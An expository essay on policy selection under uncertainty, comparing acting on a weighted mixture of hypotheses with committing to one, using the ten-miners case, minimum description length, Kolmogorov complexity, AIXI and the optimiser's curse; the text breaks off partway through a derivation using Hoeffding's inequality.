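# Simplicity and commitment in policy selection: when to act on one hypothesis instead of a mixture

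## Acting on a mixture and acting on one hypothesis

Policy selection is the problem of choosing a rule for acting before knowing how the world will respond. A doctor treating an infection of uncertain origin faces it, as does a central bank with several rival models of inflation, or a program learning a game. The agent usually has several hypotheses about the world, considers some more probable than others, and has to act before the evidence rules out all but one. It can choose the rule that does best on average across the hypotheses, weighted by their probability, or it can pick one hypothesis and follow the rule that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Decision theory has a very short argument for averaging, but people often commit to a single hypothesis, sometimes for decent reasons, so it matters when that argument applies.

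### The vocabulary, with ten miners

A case from moral philosophy is simple enough to illustrate all the definitions. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, A or B, and the rescuers do not know which. Water is about to flood the mine, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the shaft that holds the miners, all ten live. If they block the other, all the water runs to the miners and all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and one miner drowns. This version is from *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010), which takes the case from Derek Parfit's *What We Together Do* (1988). Parfit credits Donald Regan.

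A *hypothesis* is a complete account of how the world responds to the agent's actions, precise enough to give probabilities to observations. The two hypotheses here are that the miners are in A and that they are in B. The *prior* is the probability of each before any evidence, say 0.5 each. Suppose a listener at the mouth of shaft A hears knocking with probability 0.8 if the miners are there and, because sound carries underground, 0.2 if they are in B. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior weight*, the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence so far. The rescuers multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then divide by the total so that the weights sum to one. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) gives the same update for a learning agent that observes what follows each of its actions. One report of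 knocking raises A's weight from 0.5 to 0.8. A second, independent report raises it to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94.

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what to do after every possible history of observations. One policy is "block A". Another is "listen twice, then block A after two reports of knocking, block B after two reports of silence, and otherwise block neither". The *expected utility* of a policy π under a hypothesis h, written V(h, π), is its average result if h is true. If utility is the number of lives saved, "block A" has an expected utility of 10 under A and 0 under B. *Regret* is how much worse the agent did than the best fixed choice would have done in hindsight. Blocking the wrong shaft has a regret of 10, and blocking neither has a regret of 1 wherever the miners are.

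### Why averaging wins on its own terms

Write w(h) for the current weight of hypothesis h. The *mixture* is the average of the hypotheses with these weights, and the value of a policy on the mixture is

V(w, π) = Σₕ w(h) V(h, π).

An agent that hedges chooses the *Bayes-optimal policy* πₘ, which maximises this sum. An agent that commits, or *collapses* its uncertainty, picks one hypothesis k and plays πₖ, the policy that maximises V(k, π) alone.

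Hedging never has lower expected utility than acting on one hypothesis, because πₘ maximizes V(w, π) over all policies, including every πₖ. Therefore V(w, πₘ) ≥ V(w, πₖ) for every k. The two are equal only when πₖ is also optimal on the mixture, as it would be if a single policy were best under every hypothesis.

There is also a ceiling. As Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, point out, no policy can beat the average result of an agent who learns the true hypothesis before acting. They split a policy's expected shortfall from that ceiling into two parts. One part is the shortfall of the Bayes-optimal policy itself, which is the price of ignorance. The other is the policy's own shortfall from the Bayes-optimal one, and for a committed policy this is the price of committing. With the miners, if the rescuers have to act at once, the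 expected numbers of lives saved are these:

| Weight on A | Block A | Block B | Block neither | Told the shaft first | Price of committing to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.94 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

At even odds, blocking A falls five lives short of the ceiling. Ignorance accounts for one of them and commitment for the other four.

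Optimality here is relative to the mixture. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) stresses that the Bayes-optimal policy need not be the best policy for the true world. If the miners are in A, "block A" does better than the Bayes-optimal policy, but the rescuers can't act on this because they don't know where the miners are.

A weaker guarantee holds whatever the true hypothesis is, as long as it is on the agent's list. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* shows that πₘ is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under some. If every weight is positive, such a policy would have a higher weighted sum than πₘ, which is impossible because πₘ maximizes that sum. Hutter also shows that if a policy does worse than πₘ by d under one hypothesis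 and no worse under the rest, it can do better under any other hypothesis by at most d × (weight of the losing hypothesis ÷ weight of the gaining one).

Committed policies can also be Pareto-optimal, so Pareto-optimality does not rule out commitment. If the miners are in A, no policy does better than "block A". *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), which studies an agent acting for two principals with different beliefs, proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal for a pair of hypotheses exactly when some pair of weights makes it optimal. A weight of 1 on A makes "block A" optimal. Committing to a hypothesis therefore means acting on weights that the agent does not hold, and anyone who recommends it needs to justify doing so.

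The reason cannot be a flaw in the proof, which uses nothing except the meaning of "highest". It has to be something that the sum leaves out, and there are four candidates:

- **Estimation error.** The agent may only have estimates of V(h, π), in which case the policy at the top of the list may owe its place to a lucky error.
- **The cost of reasoning.** Finding the Bayes-optimal policy is generally intractable, and Kleine Buening and colleagues note that the number of history-dependent policies grows exponentially with the length of the task.
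- **Learning.** What the agent finds out depends on what it does, and an agent that compares only its next actions gives no credit for information.
- **Wrong weights.** The prior may be poor, or none of the hypotheses may be true, a situation called *misspecification*.

Learning is an argument for commitment only when the agent cannot calculate the full sum over complete policies, because that sum already includes the value of information. A single report from the listener has no value to the rescuers, since it moves the weight on A to 0.8 or 0.2, and blocking neither is still best at both weights. But a policy of listening twice saves 9.28 miners on average, against 9 without a listener. Rescuers who had already committed to A would expect to save ten by blocking it at once and would see no point in listening. *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (2020) reports the same problem in software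 agents that plan for one hypothesis at a time. Their plans contain no uncertainty, so they never take an action whose only use is to reduce it.

### The hedge that is best under no hypothesis

If p is the probability that the miners are in A, blocking A saves 10p of them on average. This beats the nine saved for certain by blocking neither only when p exceeds 0.9, and by symmetry blocking B is right only when p is below 0.1. Between those values, the rescuers should block neither, although they know that one of the other actions would save one more life. Hutter's limit gives the same threshold. Compared with blocking neither, blocking A loses nine lives if the miners are in B and gains one if they are in A, so it is worse on average when A is less than nine times as probable as B.

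Parfit calls an act objectively right if the agent would have to do it knowing all the relevant facts, and subjectively right if the agent ought to do it given what there is reason to believe. He used the case to argue that the subjectively right act need not be the one most likely to be objectively right. At even odds, the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, even though doing so has no chance of being objectively right. Parfit instead proposed judging acts by their expected goodness, which is the same weighted sum.

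Commitment remains appealing partly because a bad argument for it sounds convincing. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A. If they are in B, we ought to block B. They are in A or in B, so we ought to block A or we ought to block B. Kolodny and MacFarlane consider and reject several ways out, such as denying a premise or giving "ought" two senses. They conclude that modus ponens, the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", is not valid in general for conditionals of this kind. That is a drastic response, and the dispute over the meaning of "ought" continues in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026), which opens with the same ten miners. The dispute is about language, though, and on the practical question both works treat blocking neither as the right outcome of deliberation. Kolodny and MacFarlane expect most moral theories to agree, including ones that do not judge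 acts by their consequences.

The bad argument ignores the size of the stakes. Kolodny and MacFarlane take this point from the philosopher Allan Gibbard and illustrate it with a blind crossing on a country road. A driver shouldn't speed straight through, even though very probably no car is coming and speeding through is therefore very probably the best act in light of all the facts. If the hazard were a mud puddle instead of a collision, with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes, speeding through might be fine. So neither a ranking of policies under each hypothesis nor the posterior weight alone is enough to choose a policy. In the mine case, if blocking neither shaft saved six miners, the rescuers should block the likelier shaft once its probability passes 0.6. If blocking neither saved fewer than five, they should always block the likelier shaft.

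Hedges of this sort are common in tasks with many steps. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) ask how a reinforcement learning program, which learns from rewards, should behave in situations it did not meet in training. They imagine a robot that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. Peeking through every window works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. Reading the map at the entrance works perfectly in each training zoo, because the robot has memorised those maps. In a new zoo the robot may misread the map. If it misreads more than 5 per cent of the time, peeking is the better policy, even though it was second best in every training zoo. They also prove that the Bayes-optimal policy can include actions that are suboptimal under every hypothesis, and that a policy can be optimal under many of the hypotheses and still do badly overall.

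Acting on a single hypothesis can lead to arbitrarily bad results. In an example from *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), one action always yields 0, while another yields 1 under one hypothesis and a loss under the other. An agent that acts on a single hypothesis will sometimes choose the risky action, and its expected result gets worse without limit as the possible loss grows. An agent that averages over the hypotheses can always choose the safe action and get 0.

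### One policy is not one hypothesis

Rescuers who block neither shaft commit fully to a single policy, and they use both hypotheses to choose it. Settling on one plan has quite different drawbacks from settling on one view of the facts, though the two are easily confused.

An agent can settle on one policy without losing expected utility. Suppose it chooses π₁ with probability r and π₂ otherwise. Its expected utility is r V(w, π₁) + (1 − r) V(w, π₂), an average that cannot exceed the larger of the two values. Icard (2019) presents this in *Why Be Random?* as the standard Bayesian argument against randomising. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that, in tasks with many steps, some deterministic policy is optimal for any fixed prior, provided that its actions may depend on the history so far. Dropping a hypothesis, by contrast, removes its term from the sum over hypotheses used to calculate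 expected utility. In the rescue example, doing this at even odds meant saving four fewer lives.

In an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, acting on one hypothesis and acting on a mixture gave different results. A program saw a picture of a garment and had to name its type, losing a point for every wrong guess until it got the answer right. A standard learning algorithm produced a policy that guessed the label it rated most probable and kept repeating that guess even when it was wrong. A variant worked by elimination, trying the most probable label first, then the next. The two did equally well in training, but elimination did better on new pictures. Elimination is a single deterministic policy, and it gives up a hypothesis only when a wrong guess has refuted it. If there are two possible labels with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, elimination makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average, while the policy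 that repeats its first guess has a 0.2 chance of never getting the answer right.

Randomising does help in some circumstances. It is obviously useful to be unpredictable in games where an opponent learns the agent's strategy before moving, but Icard concentrates on limited memory. His example is an agent that must decide whether a coin lands heads 99 per cent or 90 per cent of the time and can store only its current guess. Without randomness, the best it can do is start with 99 and switch for good at the first tails. It is then right about 68 per cent of the time after 100 tosses and little better than chance after 500. If it instead returns to its first guess with a small probability whenever it sees heads, then after the first few dozen tosses it is right at least 77 per cent of the time, however long the run. This hardly supports commitment, since the random step helps by letting the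 agent return to a hypothesis it had abandoned.

Randomizing over committed policies is also a poor substitute for hedging. Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on different samples of the training levels in a set of video games, then tested on unfamiliar levels. In a maze game, training the policies separately and mixing them at the end beat a single standard policy. Training them together, with a penalty for disagreeing with the combined policy, did better still.

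### Three ways to collapse

An agent can collapse its uncertainty by selecting the hypothesis with the greatest posterior weight, called the *maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis*. In a closely related method, based on the principle of minimum description length, the agent selects the hypothesis that minimizes the total number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and then the data given it. An agent can also draw one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follow that hypothesis's best policy for a while. Or it can drop every hypothesis below some cutoff and average over the rest, which collapses its uncertainty only partially unless a single hypothesis remains.

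The three methods give different results in the miners case. With A at 0.8, selecting the most probable hypothesis means blocking A, which saves eight on average. Sampling blocks A four times in five and B otherwise, which saves 6.8 on average, so the case for sampling has to rest on what the agent learns over repeated choices. The result of dropping hypotheses depends on the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.25 removes hypothesis B, so the rescuers block A and save eight on average. A cutoff of 0.1 keeps both hypotheses, and the rescuers save nine. The low cutoff does no harm in this case, but Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities seriously damages an agent's ability to decide rationally.

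## Does Occam's razor apply to policies?

An agent that selects the hypothesis with the shortest description can defend its choice with a respectable argument that starts from a fact about codes and links brevity to probability. It is much less clear whether any similar argument exists for policies.

### Why short descriptions get high probability

Suppose a sender names items from an agreed list with codewords made of 0s and 1s, sent without gaps. The receiver can tell where each codeword ends if the code is a *prefix code*, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix code. If 01 were added, they no longer would, because a receiver who had read 0 would not know whether the codeword had ended.

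Short codewords are scarce in a prefix code. Toss a fair coin to produce an endless string of bits. The string begins with a given codeword of length l with probability 2^(−l), and it can't begin with two of the codewords at once. The probabilities therefore add up to at most one:

Σᵢ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1.

This is the *Kraft inequality*. In the example, the codeword 0 uses half of the budget, 10 uses a quarter, and the other two use an eighth each, leaving no room for a fifth item.

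The codeword lengths in any prefix code thus define a set of probabilities, with 2^(−l) for an item whose codeword is l bits long. Conversely, an item with probability p can have a codeword of about −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/8 corresponds to three bits. Giving the shortest codewords to the most probable items keeps the average message short.

Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, use this link to derive MDL from Bayes' rule. The posterior weight of a hypothesis h after data D is proportional to P(h) × P(D | h). Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the hypothesis with the greatest weight becomes the one with the smallest value of

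−log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(D | h).

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to state the data given the hypothesis. *Two-part MDL* selects the hypothesis with the smallest total, which under these code lengths is also the MAP hypothesis. But a Bayesian is supposed to have a prior about the phenomenon, while someone using MDL replaces the unknown prior with whatever prior the code implies.

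Suppose a coin lands heads in eight of ten tosses, and the two parties have agreed on a code for three kinds of hypothesis. The codeword 0 means that the coin is fair. The bits 10 and four more bits specify one of sixteen listed biases, including an 80 per cent chance of heads. The bits 11, followed by the whole sequence of results, mean that the coin was certain to produce that sequence. These codewords use up the Kraft budget exactly (1/2 + 16/64 + 1/4). The table gives the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data.

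| Hypothesis | 8 heads in 10 tosses | 32 heads in 40 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 + 40 = 41 |
| 80 per cent heads | 6 + 7.2 = 13.2 | 6 + 28.9 = 34.9 |
| Exactly these results | 12 + 0 = 12 | 42 + 0 = 42 |

After ten tosses, MDL selects the fair coin. After forty tosses with the same proportion of heads, it selects the biased coin, which now gives a total description 6.1 bits shorter and is therefore about 70 times as probable as the fair coin. The third hypothesis, a lookup table, fits the data perfectly but is never selected, because describing the table takes at least as many bits as it saves on the data.

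That code was an arbitrary choice, and *Kolmogorov complexity* is an attempt at a less arbitrary one. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. If the programs form a prefix code, the weights 2^(−K(x)) sum to at most one and can serve as a prior. A string of a million zeros has a program of about 29 bits plus a constant, because the program only has to state the number of zeros and an instruction to repeat. A sequence of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits. In Vitányi and Li's ideal version, MDL minimises K(h) + K(D | h). They show that this agrees with Bayesian selection under the 2^(−K) prior when the data are typical of the selected hypothesis. No general method can compute K, so practical versions of MDL use cruder codes.

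### How much depends on the language

The shortest program for an object depends on the programming language. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a degenerate language in which a chosen object has the codeword 0 and all its rivals have enormously long codewords. The standard reply is that one universal computer can imitate another by running an interpreter, which is a program of fixed length. Changing the language therefore changes K, the length of the shortest program, by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object.

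But the constant may be large. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the relative weights of two hypotheses can shift by a factor of 2^1000 or more. In the coin example, each toss favoured the biased hypothesis by about 0.28 bits on average, so offsetting a 1,000-bit shift would take about 3,600 tosses. Someone who only has to predict can at least wait for more data. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that a predictor using such a prior on a deterministic computable sequence makes at most a fixed multiple of K(sequence) mistakes, so a change of language adds only a bounded number of mistakes.

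Leike and Hutter prove that an agent which has to act gets no such guarantee. They study AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which gives a positive weight to every environment in a very broad class, including all the computable ones, and plays the Bayes-optimal policy for the resulting mixture. For any computable policy, however foolish, there is a language with a very short codeword for an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after the first departure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and this environment has 99 per cent of the weight, departing from the policy has an expected value of at most 0.01, so the agent follows the policy unless it expects even less from doing so. While it follows the policy, it never observes evidence against the hypothesis that departures are punished, so the weight of that hypothesis stays the same. They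 call such a prior dogmatic.

The agent in this example is hedging, but it is as stuck as one that had committed entirely to the same dogma. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can ease the problem. They also prove that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto-optimality can't rule out any policy there.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They also find it unclear how Occam's razor is relevant to decisions, except when comparing how much computation is needed. The economist Milton Friedman recommended simplicity as one criterion for choosing among equally well-supported hypotheses, but they complain that he never explained why a scientist should choose one at all, when the scientist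 could instead report what each plausible hypothesis predicts.

They are right that the Kraft inequality does not show that nature is simple. It limits the total probability, so most hypotheses on an infinite list must get tiny weights, but it leaves open which ones deserve the large weights. Their complaint about Friedman also applies to any argument that goes from simplicity straight to commitment. A prior of 2^(−K) gives every hypothesis some weight, so an agent can accept the razor in full and still hedge. This prior combines Epicurus's advice to retain every explanation that fits the data with Ockham's preference for the simplest, a combination Vitányi and Li credit to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff.

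### Utility has no budget

People also prefer simple policies, a preference Said Achmiz recommends in the essay *The Real Rules Have No Exceptions*. In Achmiz's example, someone who has resolved to eat no cookies comes across what may be the best cookies in the state. If this is a legitimate exception, Achmiz says, the person should discard the old rule and adopt a new one that covers such cases. Rules revised this way could soon become unwieldy, so Achmiz also advises, "Prefer simplicity in your rules."

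The argument from codes does not support an *instrumental* Occam's razor, a preference for simple policies to go with the preference for simple hypotheses, even though this advice seems good and suggests one. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising the weight of one hypothesis lowers the weight of others, and short codewords are worth rationing. Expected utilities have no fixed sum, so raising one policy's expected utility need not lower another's. For example, if better pumps meant that blocking neither shaft saved 9.5 miners instead of nine, blocking shaft A would still save as many as before.

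The way a policy is written down also doesn't affect its expected utility. The rescuers who listen twice can follow a sentence, "Block the shaft that both reports point to, and otherwise block neither," or a table with four rows, one for each pair of reports. With ten reports, the table would have 1,024 rows and the sentence would hardly grow. The sentence and the table prescribe the same act after every history, so they save the same number of miners. Strictly speaking, they also have the same Kolmogorov complexity, because K is the length of the shortest program for the policy, however the policy is written.

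An instrumental razor can therefore make a difference only between policies that act differently. If two such policies have equal expected utility, choosing the simpler one loses nothing, so the tie-break needs no defence. Otherwise, favouring the simpler policy can reduce expected utility. For example, "block neither" is simpler than listening twice, but an agent that chose it for its simplicity would save 0.28 fewer miners on average.

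Complicated rules are harder for people to remember, apply when tempted, and explain to others. But an agent can include these difficulties in V(h, π) like any other consequence, so they don't require a separate preference for simplicity. The whole argument assumes that the agent knows V(h, π), though, and favoring simplicity can help when it has only noisy estimates.

### Simple hypotheses have simple best policies

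One defence of the instrumental razor derives it from the ordinary one. If M is a hypothesis and π* is the best policy under M, then

K(π*) ≤ K(M) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on M. To see why, write a program in two parts. One part simulates M, which takes K(M) bits. The other lists the possible courses of events, computes the expected reward that follows each available action, and chooses the best. This second part is the same for every hypothesis, so it contributes only a constant. The complete program plays π*, and the shortest program for π* can't be longer. *Jelly Bean World* (2020), which describes a simulated world for testing learning programs, has a version of this proof in an appendix. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, had already proved a version with an extra term, K(t), for stating the length t of the task.

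If simple hypotheses have most of the weight, the best policies for the most probable hypotheses tend to have short descriptions. An agent that samples one hypothesis at a time and follows the best policy for it also tends to use policies with short descriptions.

This argument is not enough to justify a razor for policies, though. The agent ends up with a simple policy because its hypotheses are simple, without preferring simple policies. If it also penalised complicated policies, it would be counting the same consideration twice.

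The bound holds in only one direction, and Hernández-Orallo calls it very loose. A complicated hypothesis can have a trivial best policy. In one of his examples, an environment emits an incompressible stream of symbols and rewards the agent for repeating each one. Describing the environment takes many bits, but the best policy is simply to copy. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* gives a similar case, where a predictor that always answers 0 eventually predicts any sequence that ends in zeros, however complex its opening. A preference for simple hypotheses therefore does not imply a preference for simple policies. In the first example, a preference for simple policies would favour copying, while a preference for simple hypotheses would count against the hypothesis under which copying is best.

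### A mixture can be as short as its members

The bound also applies to mixtures, so it is not an argument for collapsing a mixture to a single hypothesis. The same two-part program works because a mixture assigns probabilities to observations, as a single hypothesis does. If a program can compute the mixture, then K(πₘ) ≤ K(mixture) + c, so a mixture with a short definition has a Bayes-optimal policy with a short definition.

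Mixtures often have short definitions. "Every bias that is a multiple of one millionth, equally weighted" describes a mixture of about a million hypotheses about a coin, and naming a typical one of them takes about 20 bits more. Observations change the weights but don't lengthen the policy's description, because the history is an input to the policy. "Find the most probable hypothesis given the history and act on it" is also a short description, so description length doesn't favor hedging over committing in this way. An agent that commits in advance to one of the million biases needs a longer description.

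Legg's results quantify this for prediction. Legg constructs a single predictor that eventually stops making mistakes on any sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate. It runs all such programs in parallel and predicts according to one whose output matches the sequence so far. It eliminates candidates rather than averaging over them with weights, but it keeps each one until the data refute it. Its length is at most n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, plus a constant. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits, while a predictor for just one such sequence may need roughly 1,000. Ignoring constants, covering the whole class takes about 20 more bits than committing to one of its hardest members.

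Legg also shows that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. For any predictor p, a short program can use p to generate a sequence in which every symbol is the opposite of what p predicts. This sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) plus a constant. If K(p) were much smaller than n, the sequence would have a complexity below n, and p would fail to learn it.

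A policy with a short definition can still be hard to compute. AIXI's mixture takes a few lines to define. It is the distribution over what a universal computer outputs in response to the agent's actions when it is fed random bits. Yet *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that no program computes AIXI's policy. If one did, there would be a computable environment that gave no reward while the agent followed that policy and gave full reward forever once it deviated. AIXI would learn this and deviate, contradicting the assumption that it was following the policy. Even a policy that comes close to AIXI's expected reward is guaranteed only to be *limit computable*, which means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but with no sign of when it has settled.

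Ordinary problems raise the same difficulty in a milder form. The rules of chess are short, and so is a program that searches every line of play to the end, but the program would take far too long to finish. Hernández-Orallo points out that his bounds can fail once the measure of complexity includes computing time. If there is a case for collapse here, it rests on the amount of computation required and has little to do with description length.

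### Looking where the short policies are

Another defence is that simple policies are the only ones an agent is likely to find, whether or not they are better. An agent that tested a billion programs a second would need 37 minutes to get through the roughly 2^41 programs of up to 40 bits, but 73 years for those of up to 60 bits. Assuming that a problem has a simple solution is useful if that is true, and loses the agent nothing if it is false, because the agent was never going to solve the problem anyway.

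A similar concern motivates *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021). Tasks such as driving have an enormous number of possible policies, and the paper looks for policies of low complexity as a step towards making such tasks tractable. The argument is sound for an agent that blindly tries programs in order of length, but real searches seldom work that way. People and learning algorithms improve a policy piece by piece, and can arrive at a long one without trying everything shorter. An agent that insists on a simple solution may also pass up a complicated policy that solves most of the problem.

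By Legg's theorem, any simple predictor fails completely on some simple sequence. So an agent that must handle a wide range of problems can't assume that a simple policy will be enough, even if each problem is simple.

Occam's razor applies to policies only as a rule about the order of search. Hernández-Orallo gives an example in which the best policy has a complexity of 30 and others nearly as good have a complexity of 14. It makes sense to search the simpler policies first and perhaps to stop there. But once an agent has found both kinds and knows what each policy achieves, the difficulty of finding them is no longer a reason to prefer a simpler one.

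### A prior over one's own actions

*Planning as inference* treats the choice of actions as a problem of probabilistic inference. The agent puts a prior on its unknown future actions and infers which are probable, assuming that things turn out well. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives the general form, a single joint distribution over observations, hidden states, model parameters and the agent's controls u, with an explicit prior p(u). *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) applies the idea to whole policies and defines a posterior distribution in which policies with higher expected return have higher density.

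In this setting actions do have a budget, because the probabilities of the agent's policies must sum to one. With a prior of 2^(−K(π)) and the common exponential form for reward, the weight of a policy is proportional to

2^(−K(π)) × exp(β V(w, π)),

where β sets how strongly utility counts. Maximising this means minimising K(π) − 1.44 β V(w, π), which looks very much like two-part MDL. An instrumental razor then seems to be just a special case of the ordinary one.

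The simplicity prior is an added assumption with no evident purpose. Planning as inference works without it. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, p(u) encodes which control sequences are admissible, not how short they are. If adding the prior leads the agent to a policy with lower expected utility, that looks more like a modeling error than a discovery about rational choice.

The miners case shows how arbitrary the trade-off between simplicity and expected utility is. Listening twice saves 0.28 more lives in expectation than immediately choosing to block neither shaft. With β = 1, this advantage offsets only 0.4 bits of extra policy length, so the simpler policy wins if it is even one bit shorter. With β = 100, it offsets 40 bits, which is probably enough for listening twice to win. Neither the hypotheses nor the value of a life determines β. As β grows, the weight concentrates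 on the policies with the highest expected utility, until the prior only breaks ties.

Defenders can answer that any agent that plans ahead has to represent its own actions in its model of the world, so it may as well apply everything it knows about modelling to them, including analogy and imitation. The approach also seems to work well in practice. These are fair reasons to plan this way, but they do not show that the prior over actions should favour short policies.

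*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that keeps a mixture of candidate policies as hypotheses about its own behaviour. It weights each policy by how well it predicts what the agent does, and uses the resulting forecast to estimate the value of its next action. A simplicity prior over policies is appropriate here because the policies are hypotheses, and each can be wrong about the agent. But the agent still chooses the action with the highest predicted value, and the fact that it will probably follow a simple policy is no reason for it to do so. Whether Self-AIXI acts well is a separate question. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that the original proof of its long-run optimality made unjustified assumptions, and repairs the result, up to a small margin, by having the agent occasionally explore at random.

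### Habits as simple models

Animals and people come to rely on simple policies. A driver who once had to think about every gear change can later change gear while holding a conversation. *Model averaging, optimal inference, and habit formation* (FitzGerald et al., 2014) explains this as Bayesian averaging. It proposes that the brain has several models of its surroundings, some simple and some elaborate, and weights each by its *model evidence*, the probability that the model gives to what has happened. Model evidence rises with accuracy and falls with complexity. An elaborate model gets the most weight at first because it predicts well with little experience. As a simple model's parameters improve, it may become accurate enough that its lower complexity gives it more weight than the elaborate model, and behaviour becomes habitual.

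This is compatible with the coin example, where more data favoured the more complicated hypothesis, only if the simple model, once tuned, predicts nearly as well as the complex one. Otherwise, a gain in accuracy on every observation eventually outweighs a fixed penalty, which is why FitzGerald and colleagues also say that experience can justify a complex model. They expect the simple model to predict nearly as well in stable environments, which is where habits form.

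As evidence, FitzGerald and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2014), in which people tended to favour the simpler of two ways of learning a task even when uncertainty was accounted for. They also cite a brain imaging study by Daw and colleagues (2011), which found one combined error signal where two separate systems might have produced two. Both findings fit the theory, but FitzGerald and colleagues say it still needs testing, for example by making a reward unattractive and checking whether the habit persists.

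Even if the account is correct, it describes a razor for hypotheses. The simple model gains weight because it predicts well for its complexity, and the simple behaviour follows from that. The agent also remains uncertain about which model is right. FitzGerald and colleagues call selecting a single model suboptimal and say it closely approximates averaging only when that model is strongly favoured. If the brake pedal suddenly stops working, the simple model predicts badly, its weight falls, and the driver begins to think again, which would be impossible if the driver had permanently dropped the elaborate model.

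*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) comes closer to a true instrumental razor because it applies description length to the policy itself. Its model has a default policy, which represents habit, and a controlled policy that can depart from the default when needed. The total description length is the complexity of the default plus the extra bits needed to specify the departures, much as two-part MDL adds the bits for a hypothesis to the bits for the data. If the penalty on the default's complexity is very high, the default is close to random and the controlled policy must constantly override it. If the penalty is very low, the default almost always picks the right action but is needlessly complicated. The total is shortest between these extremes, and the paper proposes that the brain strikes the same balance. The paper also uses the model to explain why people avoid tasks that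 demand a lot of mental control.

Here, policies compete for a limited capacity to override habits. An agent with unlimited capacity to do this would gain nothing from having a default.

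## Estimation error: why a simpler policy can beat the one that looks best

The calculations so far have assumed that the agent knows V(h, π), the average result of each policy under each hypothesis. Most agents have to estimate it from trials, simulations or records. Suppose the rescuers have ten routines for listening at the shafts and then deciding what to block, and they test each one in drills. Every routine actually saves 8.8 miners on average, slightly fewer than the nine who survive if the rescuers block neither shaft. If the drills measure each routine with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.4 lives, the best-looking routine will appear to save about 9.4. At least one routine will score above nine in more than 97 per cent of cases, so the rescuers will nearly always choose to listen and lose an average of 0.2 lives by doing so.

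### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it can be large. If an agent estimates the values of three options that are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. An agent that picks that option therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The highest estimate averages 1.54 with ten options and 3.24 with a thousand.

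The curse does not need biased estimates. Let V̂ᵢ be an estimate of option i that is right on average, so that its mean is the true value Vᵢ. The mean of the highest estimate is at least as great as the highest of the means:

E[max V̂ᵢ] ≥ max Vᵢ.

The option the agent picks can't be worth more than max Vᵢ, so on average its estimate is at least as high as its true value. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest one introduces a bias because the agent is more likely to pick an option it has overestimated.

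The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ more. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the agent overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average and picks the best option 73 per cent of the time; when they are three standard deviations apart, the overestimate falls to 0.07 and the agent picks the best option 98 per cent of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation error in the original paper had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

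An agent can be disappointed without having chosen badly. If every estimate is equally noisy, and the agent had no reason beforehand to expect more of one option than another, then the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though the agent should expect it to do worse than its estimate. The ranking needs to change only if some estimates are noisier than others, or if the agent expected less of some options to begin with. In the mine, blocking neither shaft always saves nine, so its estimate has no error, while the estimates for the listening routines have plenty.

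An argument for simple policies therefore has to connect complexity with estimation error. There are far more complicated policies than simple ones, so a search that includes them is more likely to find one that scores well by luck. Complicated policies also tend to depend on more quantities that the agent has to estimate.

### A budget for being misled

The number of policies leads to an explicit penalty on description length. Suppose that a policy's result always lies between 0 and 1, and that the agent scores it on n independent trials. Write V̂(π) for the average score. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the probability that the average is too flattering by ε or more:

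P(V̂(π) − V(π) ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

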